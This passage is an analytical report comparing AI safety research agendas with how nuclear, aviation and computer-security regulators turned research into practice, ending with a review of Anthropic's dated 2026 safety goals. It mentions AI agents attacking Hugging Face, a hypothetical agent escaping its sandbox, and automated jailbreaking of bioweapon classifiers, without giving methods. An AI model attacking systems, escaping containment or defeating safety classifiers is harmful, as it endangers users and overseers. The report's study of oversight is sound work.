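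Specialists in the IAPS survey placed testing for dangerous abilities, testing for deception and monitoring AI agents among the five most promising areas. But only 46 papers, about 2% of the total, are mainly about monitoring, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, control or biorisk.

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training are all agenda items, and the *Singapore Consensus* does not specify how much of the field's effort each item should get, so concentrating on some of them does not mean researchers ignored the agendas. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, with a large jump between 2023 and 2024. Both agendas behind the study's categories date from 2025, so they may have described existing work as much as they directed it. The jump probably had more to do with the arrival of chatbots that anyone could attack or study.

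Some of the concentration also comes from how Silva and Oduro counted. They counted research on how models represent information as safety even if it used a toy model, which raised the figure for interpretability. They normally counted audits for discrimination as ethics, which lowered the figure for safety. They also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Developers publish many of their tests for dangerous abilities in system cards, so finding only 11 conference papers on the subject doesn't show that such tests are rare. The figures are better evidence of what these conferences accept than of safety research as a whole.

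### What companies publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while work on bias and other problems that appear in use declined.

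To measure attention to problems that arise in use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few similar subjects. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted about 67 such papers from companies and 217 from universities, or 4% and 6% of each group's generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. They put reward hacking in a "behavioural" category with flattery, persuasion and addictive features, which has about 6 company papers and 16 university papers in total. The keyword search probably misses some papers on reward hacking, since researchers may call it "specification gaming", as Schmidt Sciences does.

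Universities have no product to protect, yet they published only slightly more than companies did on subjects where research could hurt a company's sales or help someone sue it. This complicates the explanation that Strauss and colleagues prefer, that companies avoid publishing such research because of those risks. Strauss and colleagues also estimate that between 15% and 35% of papers on testing and evaluation deal substantively with systems in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

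However, company research may affect what university researchers study. Company papers in the sample received 78 citations on average, compared with 22 for university papers. A doctoral student choosing a topic may well pay more attention to a famous company paper than to an agenda, especially if the company's method is easy to extend.

### Whether red-teaming papers solve the right problems

A popular agenda item can still attract the wrong research. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that this has happened with red-teaming, the second-largest subject in Silva and Oduro's count. Their paper, *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They accept that researchers have found serious weaknesses in models trained to refuse harmful requests, but argue that the many conference submissions, taken together,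 do not prioritize the right problems.

Wang and colleagues want researchers to prioritize testing products against clear safety specifications over abstract social biases or ethical principles, to imitate what real attackers might do, and to study the whole system around a model. A company can detect and ban malicious users, for example, so a prompt that defeats the model in a laboratory may be less useful against the deployed product. Deployment also brings new threats that a test of the model alone would miss.

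Silva and Oduro would disagree with some of this, since they say safety research neglects racial harm. Calling a bias "abstract" also makes work on it easier to postpone than if someone had traced the bias to particular users. But Silva and Oduro, Wang and colleagues, and Strauss and colleagues all conclude, from different starting points, that researchers pay too little attention to systems in use, which makes the conclusion more credible than any one paper would.

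### Why the gap exists

Publication incentives partly explain this. A researcher can attack a public model, report how often the attack works and compare the result with earlier papers. Auditing a deployed system takes longer, and the result may apply to only one product. The near-universal use of automated metrics fits this explanation. So does Schmidt Sciences' warning about benchmarks, which suggests that applicants bring the same habits to their proposals. Neither proves it, because automated metrics are often the right tool.

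Access probably matters more for research on deployed systems, because companies hold the user logs, incident reports and internal measurements that such research needs, and outsiders usually get only fragments. But access can't be the whole explanation, since company researchers have it and still publish little. Strauss and colleagues suggest that company researchers lack a reason to publish, and that the outsiders who have one lack the data, which would explain why the figures are low for both groups. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a count of papers whether it is right, or whether there is simply little interest in the research, or companies are doing it and keeping it internal.

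Cost should matter most for dangerous-capability testing. A student can study the internals of a small model cheaply. But a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs specialists and secure facilities, and publishing the details may be dangerous. Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI both offer computing power as well as money. If cost is the main obstacle, the mix of subjects in conference papers should start to change in 2027 and 2028, at least in the areas these two organizations fund.

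Agenda writers might be wrong, though. People who work on a problem every day often learn that it is hopeless, or that a related one is about to become tractable, well before anyone revises the agenda. Agent foundations, the subject of MIRI's 2014 agenda, accounts for only 37 of the papers, and most researchers may have looked at it and reasonably decided they could make more progress elsewhere. The funders partly accept this. UK AISI welcomes projects that address its two challenges but none of the listed problems, and Schmidt Sciences calls its questions guidance rather than a checklist.

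This is a good defence of researchers who avoid a question because they doubt it has an answer. It is less convincing for monitoring and dangerous-capability testing, because the specialists in the IAPS survey, mostly researchers themselves, rated both highly for tractability. But they were judging what an extra $10 million could achieve, so researchers may want to do this work and lack the money for it.

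The defence is weakest for audits of deployed systems. Researchers in AI ethics already do them, so the method works in some cases, and outsiders' main difficulty is getting the records. More grants alone will not solve that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all back the Alignment Project, but the support it advertises to researchers is money, computing and expert advice, not records of how the companies' products behave in use. A funder has no power to demand those records.

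## Turning research into rules: nuclear power, aviation and computer security

A regulator, unlike a funder, can demand a company's records and order it to change its equipment. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can turn its safety research into rules that every plant has to follow. US airlines have adopted many safety measures by voluntary agreement, working with their regulator. In computer security, US researchers have published lists of hard problems since the 1990s, but no software company has to act on them.

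### How a concern becomes a nuclear requirement

The NRC calls a safety concern a "generic issue" if it affects more than one plant and no existing rule or programme deals with it. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* (NUREG-0933) records what happened to each one. The generic issues programme has had a legal basis since 1977, when Congress told the NRC to draw up a plan for unresolved safety issues, correct them, and report its progress every year.

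The NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures* describes how the programme worked from 1983 to 1999, when most of the issues passed through it:

1. **Identification.** NRC staff, the agency's advisory committee or someone else reported a concern.
2. **Prioritisation.** Staff estimated how much risk a solution would remove and what it would cost. An issue always ranked high if it exceeded certain thresholds, such as a core-melt frequency of one in 100,000 per reactor per year, or if the uncertainty was so large that it might well exceed them. Staff dropped an issue that came to less than 1% of the thresholds.
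3. **Resolution.** Staff planned the research, with milestones and named responsibilities, and looked for a technical solution in tests, experiments and operating records. They then compared the costs and benefits of possible new requirements. If a change was necessary for adequate protection of the public, the NRC imposed it whatever it cost. If it would only improve on adequate protection, it had to pass an analysis of nine factors.
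4. **Imposition.** The NRC issued a rule or guidance, and each company that ran an affected plant prepared a schedule. The aim was to finish the work within two refuelling outages, and in no more than three years.
5. **Implementation.** The company changed the plant and had 30 days after finishing to certify this in writing.
6. **Verification.** NRC inspectors could check the work and ask for more.

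The NRC tried several ways of ranking the issues before settling on one. It sorted them by importance in 1977 and by type in early 1978. It then tried broad categories of risk, followed by a points system that it abandoned as too subjective after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In December 1983 it approved the method based on risk and cost. The NRC stopped ranking issues after 1999 and treated every issue that passed screening as highly significant. Since 2015 the process has had three stages: screening, assessment and implementation.

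### What happened to 876 issues

The NRC's summary table covers 876 issues, some of which concern licensing or the environment rather than safety. The NRC resolved 423 of them and dropped 144. Most of the others overlapped with another issue or went into a separate programme. The NRC counts an issue as resolved even if it formally decides that no new requirement is necessary, so a resolved issue did not always require a plant to change.

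Safety issues from the action plan that the NRC wrote after Three Mile Island had very different outcomes from the new issues that people raised separately. These were the two largest groups of issues.

| Outcome | Three Mile Island plan | New issues |
|---|---|---|
| Sent straight to implementation | 84 | 0 |
| Resolved with a new rule or guidance | 66 | 24 |
| Resolved without one | 69 | 66 |
| Dropped | 21 | 108 |
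| Covered by another issue | 46 | 54 |
| Unfinished | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 286 | 258 |

More than half of the issues from the accident plan (150 of 286) led to new rules or guidance or went straight to implementation, compared with 9% of the new issues. The accident presumably made the NRC and the industry more willing to act, but it also gave investigators specific faults to correct. Anyone could propose a new issue, and some proposals had little merit. The NRC's willingness to drop issues is a strength, and the consensus conferences on AI safety have no comparable procedure for deciding that a topic needs no more work.

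### Station blackout

A nuclear reactor produces heat even after it shuts down, and many of the systems that remove the heat need alternating current. If the outside grid fails, diesel generators at the plant should start. If they fail too, the plant is in a station blackout. The NRC's *Station Blackout* explains that concern about blackouts arose because generators had repeatedly failed to start or keep running, and several plants had lost all outside power. In 1975 a major risk study of two plants found that a blackout could be an important part of the total risk at one of them.

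The NRC designated blackout an unresolved safety issue in 1980, and its staff spent the next eight years on technical studies. On 21 June 1988 it published a rule requiring every plant to be able to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length. The length depended on how many generators the plant had, how reliable they were, how often the grid failed there and how long repairs would probably take. Companies could choose how to meet the requirement, for example by buying another generator, extending the life of their batteries or writing better procedures.

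The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* later compared the results with what staff had predicted in 1988:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that wrote procedures and trained staff | 100 | 108 |
| Plants that modified equipment | 39 | 72 |
| Fall in estimated core damage from blackouts, per million reactor-years | 26 | 32 |
| Cost to the industry and the NRC | $61.5 million | $237 million |

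Staff got the cost wrong mainly because they had not expected companies to install 19 additional power supplies, which cost about $174 million. Companies had their own reasons for buying them, since an extra generator let a plant take another out of service for longer without shutting down the reactor. The NRC estimated that this flexibility was worth $50 million.

In 1986, before the rule, only 11 of 78 plants surveyed had a formal programme to keep their generators reliable. After the rule, all of them did, which is unusually good evidence that a research item changed engineering practice. The NRC had taken up the issue six years before the survey, so publicity and research had apparently not been enough without a rule.

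The fall in risk is harder to credit entirely to the rule, because the "before" figure is an estimate and faults at the plants themselves caused a loss of outside power about half as often in 1980–1996 as in 1968–1985. But several companies also calculated the risk at their own plants with and without particular changes, which separates the effect of a change from that of a better grid. Two new generators at Turkey Point in Florida cut the estimated frequency of core damage from all causes by 20%. At Monticello in Minnesota, a procedure for disconnecting equipment to save the batteries cut it by 17%. Both reductions are still results from a model.

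Turkey Point soon needed its new generators, when Hurricane Andrew cut off the grid in August 1992 and water damage disabled five older backup generators. Three and a half days into the storm, one of the plant's two original safety generators stopped for two and a half hours. According to the NRC, without the new generators the other original one would have been 19% over its rated load and would most likely have failed too.

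But the rule took a long time, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous* blames on more than a decade of "strenuous objections" from the industry. The rule's success also depended on which blackouts the NRC had considered. Plants had chosen to prepare for four or eight hours without AC power, and the NRC's review concluded that no further general action was warranted. In 2011, a tsunami disabled the Fukushima plant in Japan. Power Magazine reports that in March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to cope indefinitely without its installed AC power supplies.

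### Slow research and unverified repairs

Another issue shows how a regulator can close a question before researchers understand it. After a large pipe break in a reactor, pumps recirculate water from the bottom of the containment building through strainers. Loose insulation and paint could block the strainers and stop the cooling. The NRC's *Assessment of Debris Accumulation on PWR Sump Performance* gives the history:

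- The NRC designated the problem an unresolved safety issue in January 1979 and resolved it with new guidance in October 1985.
- Research on a different type of reactor then revealed ways of failing that the NRC had not considered. By 1996 it had a new action plan, and in 2001 calculations confirmed that the problem was credible.
- In 2004 the NRC asked companies for evaluations and schedules. Nearly all of them promised to modify their strainers.
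- Tests then showed that chemical reactions in the water could make the blockage worse. In 2010 the NRC rejected industry tests that supposedly showed there would be less debris.
- The NRC closed the issue in July 2019, after plants had installed larger strainers.

Forty years passed between the first designation and the last closure. Much of the delay was a research problem, since no rule could specify an adequate strainer until someone knew how debris and chemicals would behave together. But the regulator had a continuing duty to manage the issue and could reopen it when the evidence changed, whereas a one-off research agenda leaves nobody to do that.

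Companies also do not always carry out the requirements a regulator issues. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), which is highly critical of the NRC, counted 76 high-priority improvements that companies had still not made, spread over at least 62 plants. The NRC had yet to verify another 389 that companies said they had made. The NRC's totals of resolved issues therefore do not show how many plants were repaired. The station blackout review is more useful because it covers what each plant had done.

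### Voluntary safety measures in US aviation

Aviation regulators can also impose rules, but the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which US government and industry set up in 1997, works by consensus. Its members use accident data to decide what to do and commit to it voluntarily. *Safer Skies*, an article from the airline pilots' union ALPA, describes joint teams that analysed airline accidents and separate joint teams that worked on implementation. According to slides hosted by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, CAST analyses the data, agrees on the problems and the measures to address them, sets priorities, and fits the measures into its existing plan. Airlines, manufacturers and the government then carry out the measures, and CAST encourages other countries to adopt them.

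The ranking measures accidents in "full planeloads". An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as one, and an accident that kills half of them counts as half, whatever the size of the aircraft. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 accidents add up to 13.9 planeloads, divided by type of accident, such as loss of control in flight or flying a working aircraft into the ground. This measure prevents planners from giving too much weight to common accidents that rarely kill anyone. CAST can calculate how much each type of accident has contributed to the harm, which the specialists who rated AI safety research could not do for the risks they considered.

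CAST's original goal was to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% by 2007. The *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, says that CAST achieved an 83% cut by putting the most promising measures into practice. A handout from NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008 but credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". In *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, attributes a 95% fall in deaths per 100 million passengers over 20 years to several programmes, including CAST, data sharing, voluntary reports from staff and the airlines' own safety management systems.

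Flying was also becoming safer long before CAST existed. Werfelman (2024) describes a study that found the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. The 83% fall for US airlines from 1998 to 2008, CAST's first decade, left about a third as much risk as that trend would have. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure risk differently, and because accidents are so few, at 13.9 planeloads in 23 years, that one bad crash can change the average for several years. New aircraft and new regulations could also explain part of any real improvement over the trend.

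Later government targets can't have put much pressure on anyone. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), a US government progress report, shows a limit of 6.7 deaths per 100 million people aboard in 2016, when the actual rate was 0.6. In 2020 the limit was 5.7 and the rate was 0.76. Airlines could have become several times more dangerous and still met the target. The targets do let outsiders follow the results each year.

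The airlines in CAST made their voluntary commitments in partnership with a government that could have regulated instead, and a fatal crash is public, expensive and bad for the whole industry. CAST therefore does not show that voluntary commitments work as well as rules. AI developers do not yet face the same pressure over a failure that happens inside a company or that users never notice.

### Europe's roadmap for AI in aviation

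The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to write rules before there is much of an accident record to learn from. It wants to approve AI systems that help pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff. AIN, an aviation news outlet, dates the first edition of EASA's AI Roadmap to February 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, published in May 2023, classifies systems by how much they leave to people. Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's supervision, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention.

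Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives 2024 to 2027 as the dates of the "consolidation phase", in which the agency extends its guidance and begins to write rules. This is what it had produced by September 2026, according to EASA (2026):

- **March 2024:** a second concept paper, with refined guidance for Level 1 and new guidance for Level 2.
- **10 November 2025:** a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, known as NPA 2025-07.
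- **3 June 2026:** a draft of the third concept paper. EASA says that it covers Level 3 and additional techniques such as reinforcement learning, and is the last concept paper the roadmap foresees.

Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that the November 2025 proposal sets out a general framework, which a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 account mentions only the first and still calls it a proposal. By then, more than six years after its first edition, the roadmap had led to guidance and draft specifications but apparently no finished rule. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* page calls the roadmap a "living document" to be amended every year, but the edition there is still from 2023.

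The technology explains some of the delay. Aviation engineers normally break down a requirement for the whole aircraft into requirements for each piece of software, which they can then check. EASA points out that this is difficult with machine learning, because a system's behaviour depends on its training data and may change with an update or a new environment. The agency therefore had to support research before it could specify what evidence to ask for. One project examined how to show that training data is complete and representative, and that a model will still work on cases it has not seen. The NRC uses research in a similar way, since the regulator is waiting to put the results into a requirement.

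EASA has also decided that a company cannot satisfy the agency simply by putting a person in charge of the system. The company must show that the person's role is realistic, including in an emergency, and that the person has suitable training, alerts and a way to take over. The safety operator in the Uber crash had a way to take over but was looking at her phone.

### Thirty years of hard security problems

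Computer security has had lists of research problems for much longer than AI safety. The InfoSec Research Council, a group of US federal research sponsors, issued the first hard problem list in the mid-1990s and updated it in 2005. The council no longer exists, and the National Academies published the next list in the series in 2025. *Cyber Hard Problems* identifies ten areas.

Measuring security is on all three lists. The first list included "metrics for security", and the 2005 list included "enterprise-level security metrics", meaning a way for an organisation to tell how secure it is and whether a change has helped. The first of the ten problems in the 2025 report is "risk assessment and trust", which the National Academies describe as the huge challenge of evaluating security reliably. The first two lists also both include, under different names, the problems of building a large secure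 system from smaller parts and keeping a service running during an attack meant to make it unavailable.

The National Academies offer two main explanations for why such problems persist. The first is that human behaviour, social factors and misaligned incentives often cause them. This explanation fits the measurement problem particularly well, because customers who cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one have little reason to pay more for security, and sellers then have little reason to provide it. A researcher might therefore find a better way to build the product without changing what companies sell.

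The second explanation is that the problem has grown. The National Academies note that since the earlier lists, systems have become far more complex, attackers more sophisticated and supply chains more global, and companies have moved much of their computing to the cloud. John Manferdelli, who chaired the committee, says in SoS-VO's *Confronting Core Problems in Cybersecurity* that cyberattacks are a worsening problem because so much more now depends on computer systems. A heading that appears in both 1995 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the research failed. Engineers may have solved the 1995 version of the problem while newer systems became much harder to protect. The NRC had an easier task with station blackout, because it could list every plant and every generator.

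These lists also reach companies only indirectly. The National Academies hope the 2025 report will guide investment by federal agencies, industry leaders and researchers. Some may follow it, and the committee made this easier by describing the problems from the point of view of people who adopt and use the technology. But no US agency licenses software in general as the NRC licenses reactors, so if a researcher solved one of the ten problems, nobody would have the job of deciding whether software companies must use the solution.

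### What AI safety has in 2026

These cases differ in whether someone can require a change, whether accident data exist, whether the technology stays the same long enough to regulate, and whether someone is responsible for each item until it is finished.

| | Power to require a change | Accident data | Stable technology | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Yes | Few accidents, many equipment records | Yes | NRC |
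| US airlines | Yes, but CAST is voluntary | Yes | Mostly | CAST |
| European aviation AI | Yes | Little so far | No | EASA |
| US security lists | Not for software in general | Many attacks, no agreed measure | No | None after the council closed |
| AI safety | Partly | Beginning | No | None for the field's agendas |

AI safety has more legal authority behind it than when most of its research agendas were published. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that do not comply. It can also appoint experts to evaluate a model and, if they find a serious risk, ask the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force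 since January 2026, is weaker. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire independent auditors for their models.

The incident reports that both laws require could eventually give AI safety some of the data that CAST had from the start. So far, researchers mostly depend on what companies choose to publish, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face. To calculate an incident rate, they would also need a measure of how much AI agents are used. Aviation analysts can use the number of flights, but AI agents have no agreed equivalent, and their tasks range from answering an email to working unsupervised for days.

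No one in AI safety has the NRC's job of following each issue from the first report until it is fixed. The NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2015) directive specifies which officials appoint the reviewers, approve a solution and report to Congress. A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, which is a little like proposing a generic issue. But nobody has to decide whether each item in the Singapore Consensus needs a rule, more research or nothing. UK AISI has a research agenda and tests models, but it cannot order a developer to change one.

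The instability of the technology may be the hardest of these to deal with. The NRC took eight years to write the blackout rule, and the reactors were still there when it finished, but an AI developer would have replaced its models many times in that period. Regulators could reduce this problem by copying the form of the blackout rule, which specified how long a plant must cope with a blackout and left the method to the company. An AI rule might require a developer to detect and stop an agent within a fixed time after it leaves its sandbox, using any monitor the developer chooses. The requirement would still apply to the next model, and testers could check compliance by attempting an escape.

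Such a rule would also be easier to evaluate. The NRC concluded from its blackout review that new regulations should include quantitative objectives, so that reviewers can later compare the results with what the regulator expected. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art but sets no target for how much safer models should become, so anyone doing a similar review in ten years would have no prediction to check.

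## Dated safety goals inside AI companies

No regulator tracks AI safety research priorities until someone acts on them, but a company can track its own. In February 2026 Anthropic set eight safety goals with dates, and it has since published updates on whether it met them. This record covers only eight months at one company, but it shows what happened to each goal in enough detail to examine whether the dates made any difference.

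### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions matched levels of AI capability to safeguards, and implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, removed that implication and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic now has to:

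- keep a list of "ambitious but achievable" goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy;
- give the full list to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps to choose the board), and publish a version without the sensitive details;
- report whether it has met the goals, and set new ones when it has;
- discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

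About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess results, so they could object if Anthropic stopped publishing updates but not if it graded a goal too generously. The trust has a little more power because Anthropic (2026) changed the policy in April to let it request an external review of a Risk Report, which should include any missed roadmap goals. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, keeps both provisions.

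Anthropic (2026) described the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" when it announced the new policy. It gave three reasons for loosening the old system: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. A binding goal could also commit staff to a measure that later looks like a poor use of their time.

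### Why publicity might be enough

Anthropic's main evidence that a public goal can get separate departments to cooperate comes from the old policy. To meet its standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company built classifiers. These programs scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic published non-binding plans for these safeguards in October 2024 and activated the safeguards in May 2025.

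Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, according to GovAI, believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the policy. Researchers had to build the classifiers, engineers had to run them without slowing the product too much, other staff had to decide which customers to exempt, and outside companies that serve the models had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities. The people in charge of the work could cite a public goal that had the leadership's support, and anyone who held up the work could expect to have to explain why.

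This is a plausible account from someone who saw the work closely. But the old policy also gave the company a stronger reason to finish safeguards, because a new model could be delayed without them, whereas a missed roadmap date is mostly embarrassing.

Karnofsky answers that the threat to stop was never the main source of pressure. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews are strong incentives too. He also argues that the old policy worked badly when its goals were out of reach. Staff felt little urgency about the safeguards for later levels because nobody saw a realistic way to build them in time. There was also strong pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold, since crossing it could have forced the company to stop. People might therefore get more work done when they believe they can meet their goals. Karnofsky accepts that it is an open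 question whether the roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

The old policy's dates were also flexible. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension may have been sensible, but any company that sets its own deadlines can extend them.

### The record to October 2026

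Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed, changed or dropped. Together with the current roadmap, it gives this record:

| Goal | First date | Changes | Status on 19 October 2026 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects begun by 2 April, with new dates of 15 May and 30 September; the first then moved to 30 September | Complete | Short description of two prototypes |
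| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete | Anthropic's statement that it finished the report on 29 March |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Complete | Published framework |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | New wording in July on when to publish revisions | Retired | Short account of each part, system cards, Risk Reports |
| Internal red-teaming that matches or beats the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Complete | Summary of 24 comparisons |
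| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Central records of AI development, with AI looking for problems | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | – |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open | – |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Added in October | Open | – |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added in October | Open | – |

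Goals marked "complete" differ widely in what they achieved. The data-retention goal required only an internal report on how long Anthropic should keep the customer data it needs to detect misuse. Anthropic had promised either to set a follow-up goal or to announce that it would not, and in May it chose not to set one. It was already planning a major project on data retention and thought "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure. So Anthropic itself doubts that a public deadline always helps, even for work that needs a lot of coordination.

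To meet the policy goal, Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, a document dated June and written mainly for the US federal government. The goal did not require Congress to adopt the proposals, and Anthropic counted it as complete on 8 July. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that by October the company was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing bill.

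In February Anthropic had also stated its confidence in meeting several goals. It was highly confident about the two April goals and met both, the first perhaps a day late. It was moderately confident about red-teaming, which it finished early, and about much of the constitution goal, which it retired. These few results suggest that the goals were achievable but not trivial.

### The security projects

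Anthropic chose two projects in April. One was a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and equally strict physical protection. The first phase, due on 15 May, was to list the necessary components and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. The other was a method for proving that a model's output came from a particular set of weights (numerical parameters), so that an attacker could not secretly alter the model. A prototype of the method was due on 30 September.

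On 5 May Anthropic moved the first deadline to 30 September as well, and put the resources into its broad security goal for 2027. It also said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic says it finished both projects on the new date. Staff had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure any loss of productivity. They had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work".

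Whether this counts as success depends on which part of the goal is being judged. The deadline applied only to the list and the estimate, and Anthropic went further by building prototypes. But the project's description had included physical controls since February, and a network with no internet connection still needs protection from someone who walks into the building. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved the substantive components".

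Some engineering practices did change. While developing the second prototype, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, the text that passes in and out of its models. The signatures have already revealed one harmless fault. This counts as adoption because the company now uses the method routinely. Anthropic has also begun to put controls from the first project's list into production, but its isolated networks are still prototypes.

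The roadmap probably contributed to the signatures. Anthropic started the project to meet a roadmap goal, and the project was not among the candidates published in February, so the goal apparently led the company to find something to work on. However, its security staff may have wanted to do this anyway, and Anthropic had other reasons to improve security in 2026, including its growing number of datacentres. The May deadline had much less effect, because Anthropic moved it as soon as it preferred to use the resources elsewhere. Keeping to the date might have been worse for security if the other work was more urgent.

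### The review of training data

Claude's constitution is a document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Under the roadmap, the company would review a representative sample of the data and rewards that shape a model after its initial training. It would look for the kinds of serious conflict with the constitution that Claude itself could detect.

Anthropic ran this review and found nothing beyond what its existing checks had already caught, so it stopped running the review routinely. A more recent run on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. Anthropic retired the whole goal in October.

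The roadmap may have had its clearest effect here, because Anthropic already had other checks and seems to have added this one to meet the goal. But engineering practice later returned to roughly what it had been. That could be the right result, since a company should be able to drop a check that takes time and finds nothing. A binding goal might have led Anthropic to keep the check for appearances.

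Still, finding nothing new is weak evidence that the data was good unless Claude is known to catch problems that the existing checks miss. Anthropic could test this by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the review catches, but its update does not mention such a test. The company's handling of training data had faults in this period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic commissioned Claude to review a Risk Report and published the review. Claude pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The constitution review may not have been suited to finding such leaks, but they are a reason not to rely too much on the existing checks.

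Anthropic did better on the goal's other parts. It kept the constitution public and up to date, and measured its models against it. It also tested its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. In July it had reworded its promise to publish revisions within 90 days, so that the period starts when it deploys a model trained on the revised text rather than when it makes the revision internally. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it also makes the promise easier to keep.

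Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. The roadmap continues to list consistent alignment audits among the things the company expects to have in place before AI can automate the work of top research teams.

### The red-teaming result

Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past its safeguards. To see whether its own automated system could match their combined efforts, it compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026. For each of eight questions on each of three generations of classifier, it compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while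 the bounties had taken weeks to months.

This is the strongest evidence for any goal on the roadmap, because Anthropic had set the comparison in advance and the opponents had a financial reason to do well. There are several reasons for caution, though:

- The 24 results are not independent. A system that can extract an answer to one question from one classifier will probably manage it with the next generation too.
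- A crowd is useful partly for its variety. Beating the best submission for each pair does not show that the system found every kind of attack that hundreds of people found between them.
- The summary does not explain who scored the attacks, whether the system had learned from the human submissions, or whether it had better access to the classifiers.
- The goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, but the comparison covered only biological ones.

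Anthropic plans to publish a longer account, which may settle some of this.

The result shows that the method works, but not that Anthropic has adopted it. Adoption would require engineers to run the system routinely on new classifiers and fix the weaknesses it finds, and the update does not report whether they do. Better attacks also help only where the classifiers are running. According to The Next Web's headline, Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million chats with contractors, which red-teaming the filters would not have revealed.

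The deadline is hard to credit with much, since Anthropic finished almost three months early. The goal may have helped the team get staff and computing power in the spring. But automated attacks also improve as AI models do, so ordinary progress may explain much of the result, just as it raises scores on many safety benchmarks.

### Who does the grading

Anthropic chose the goals, the dates and the tests, and it decided whether it had passed. GovAI criticized this in its assessment of the policy, describing the company as effectively "grading its own homework". It suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. GovAI was still fairly positive overall, because the old policy had named future safety standards without properly defining them, and progress towards concrete goals is easier to judge.

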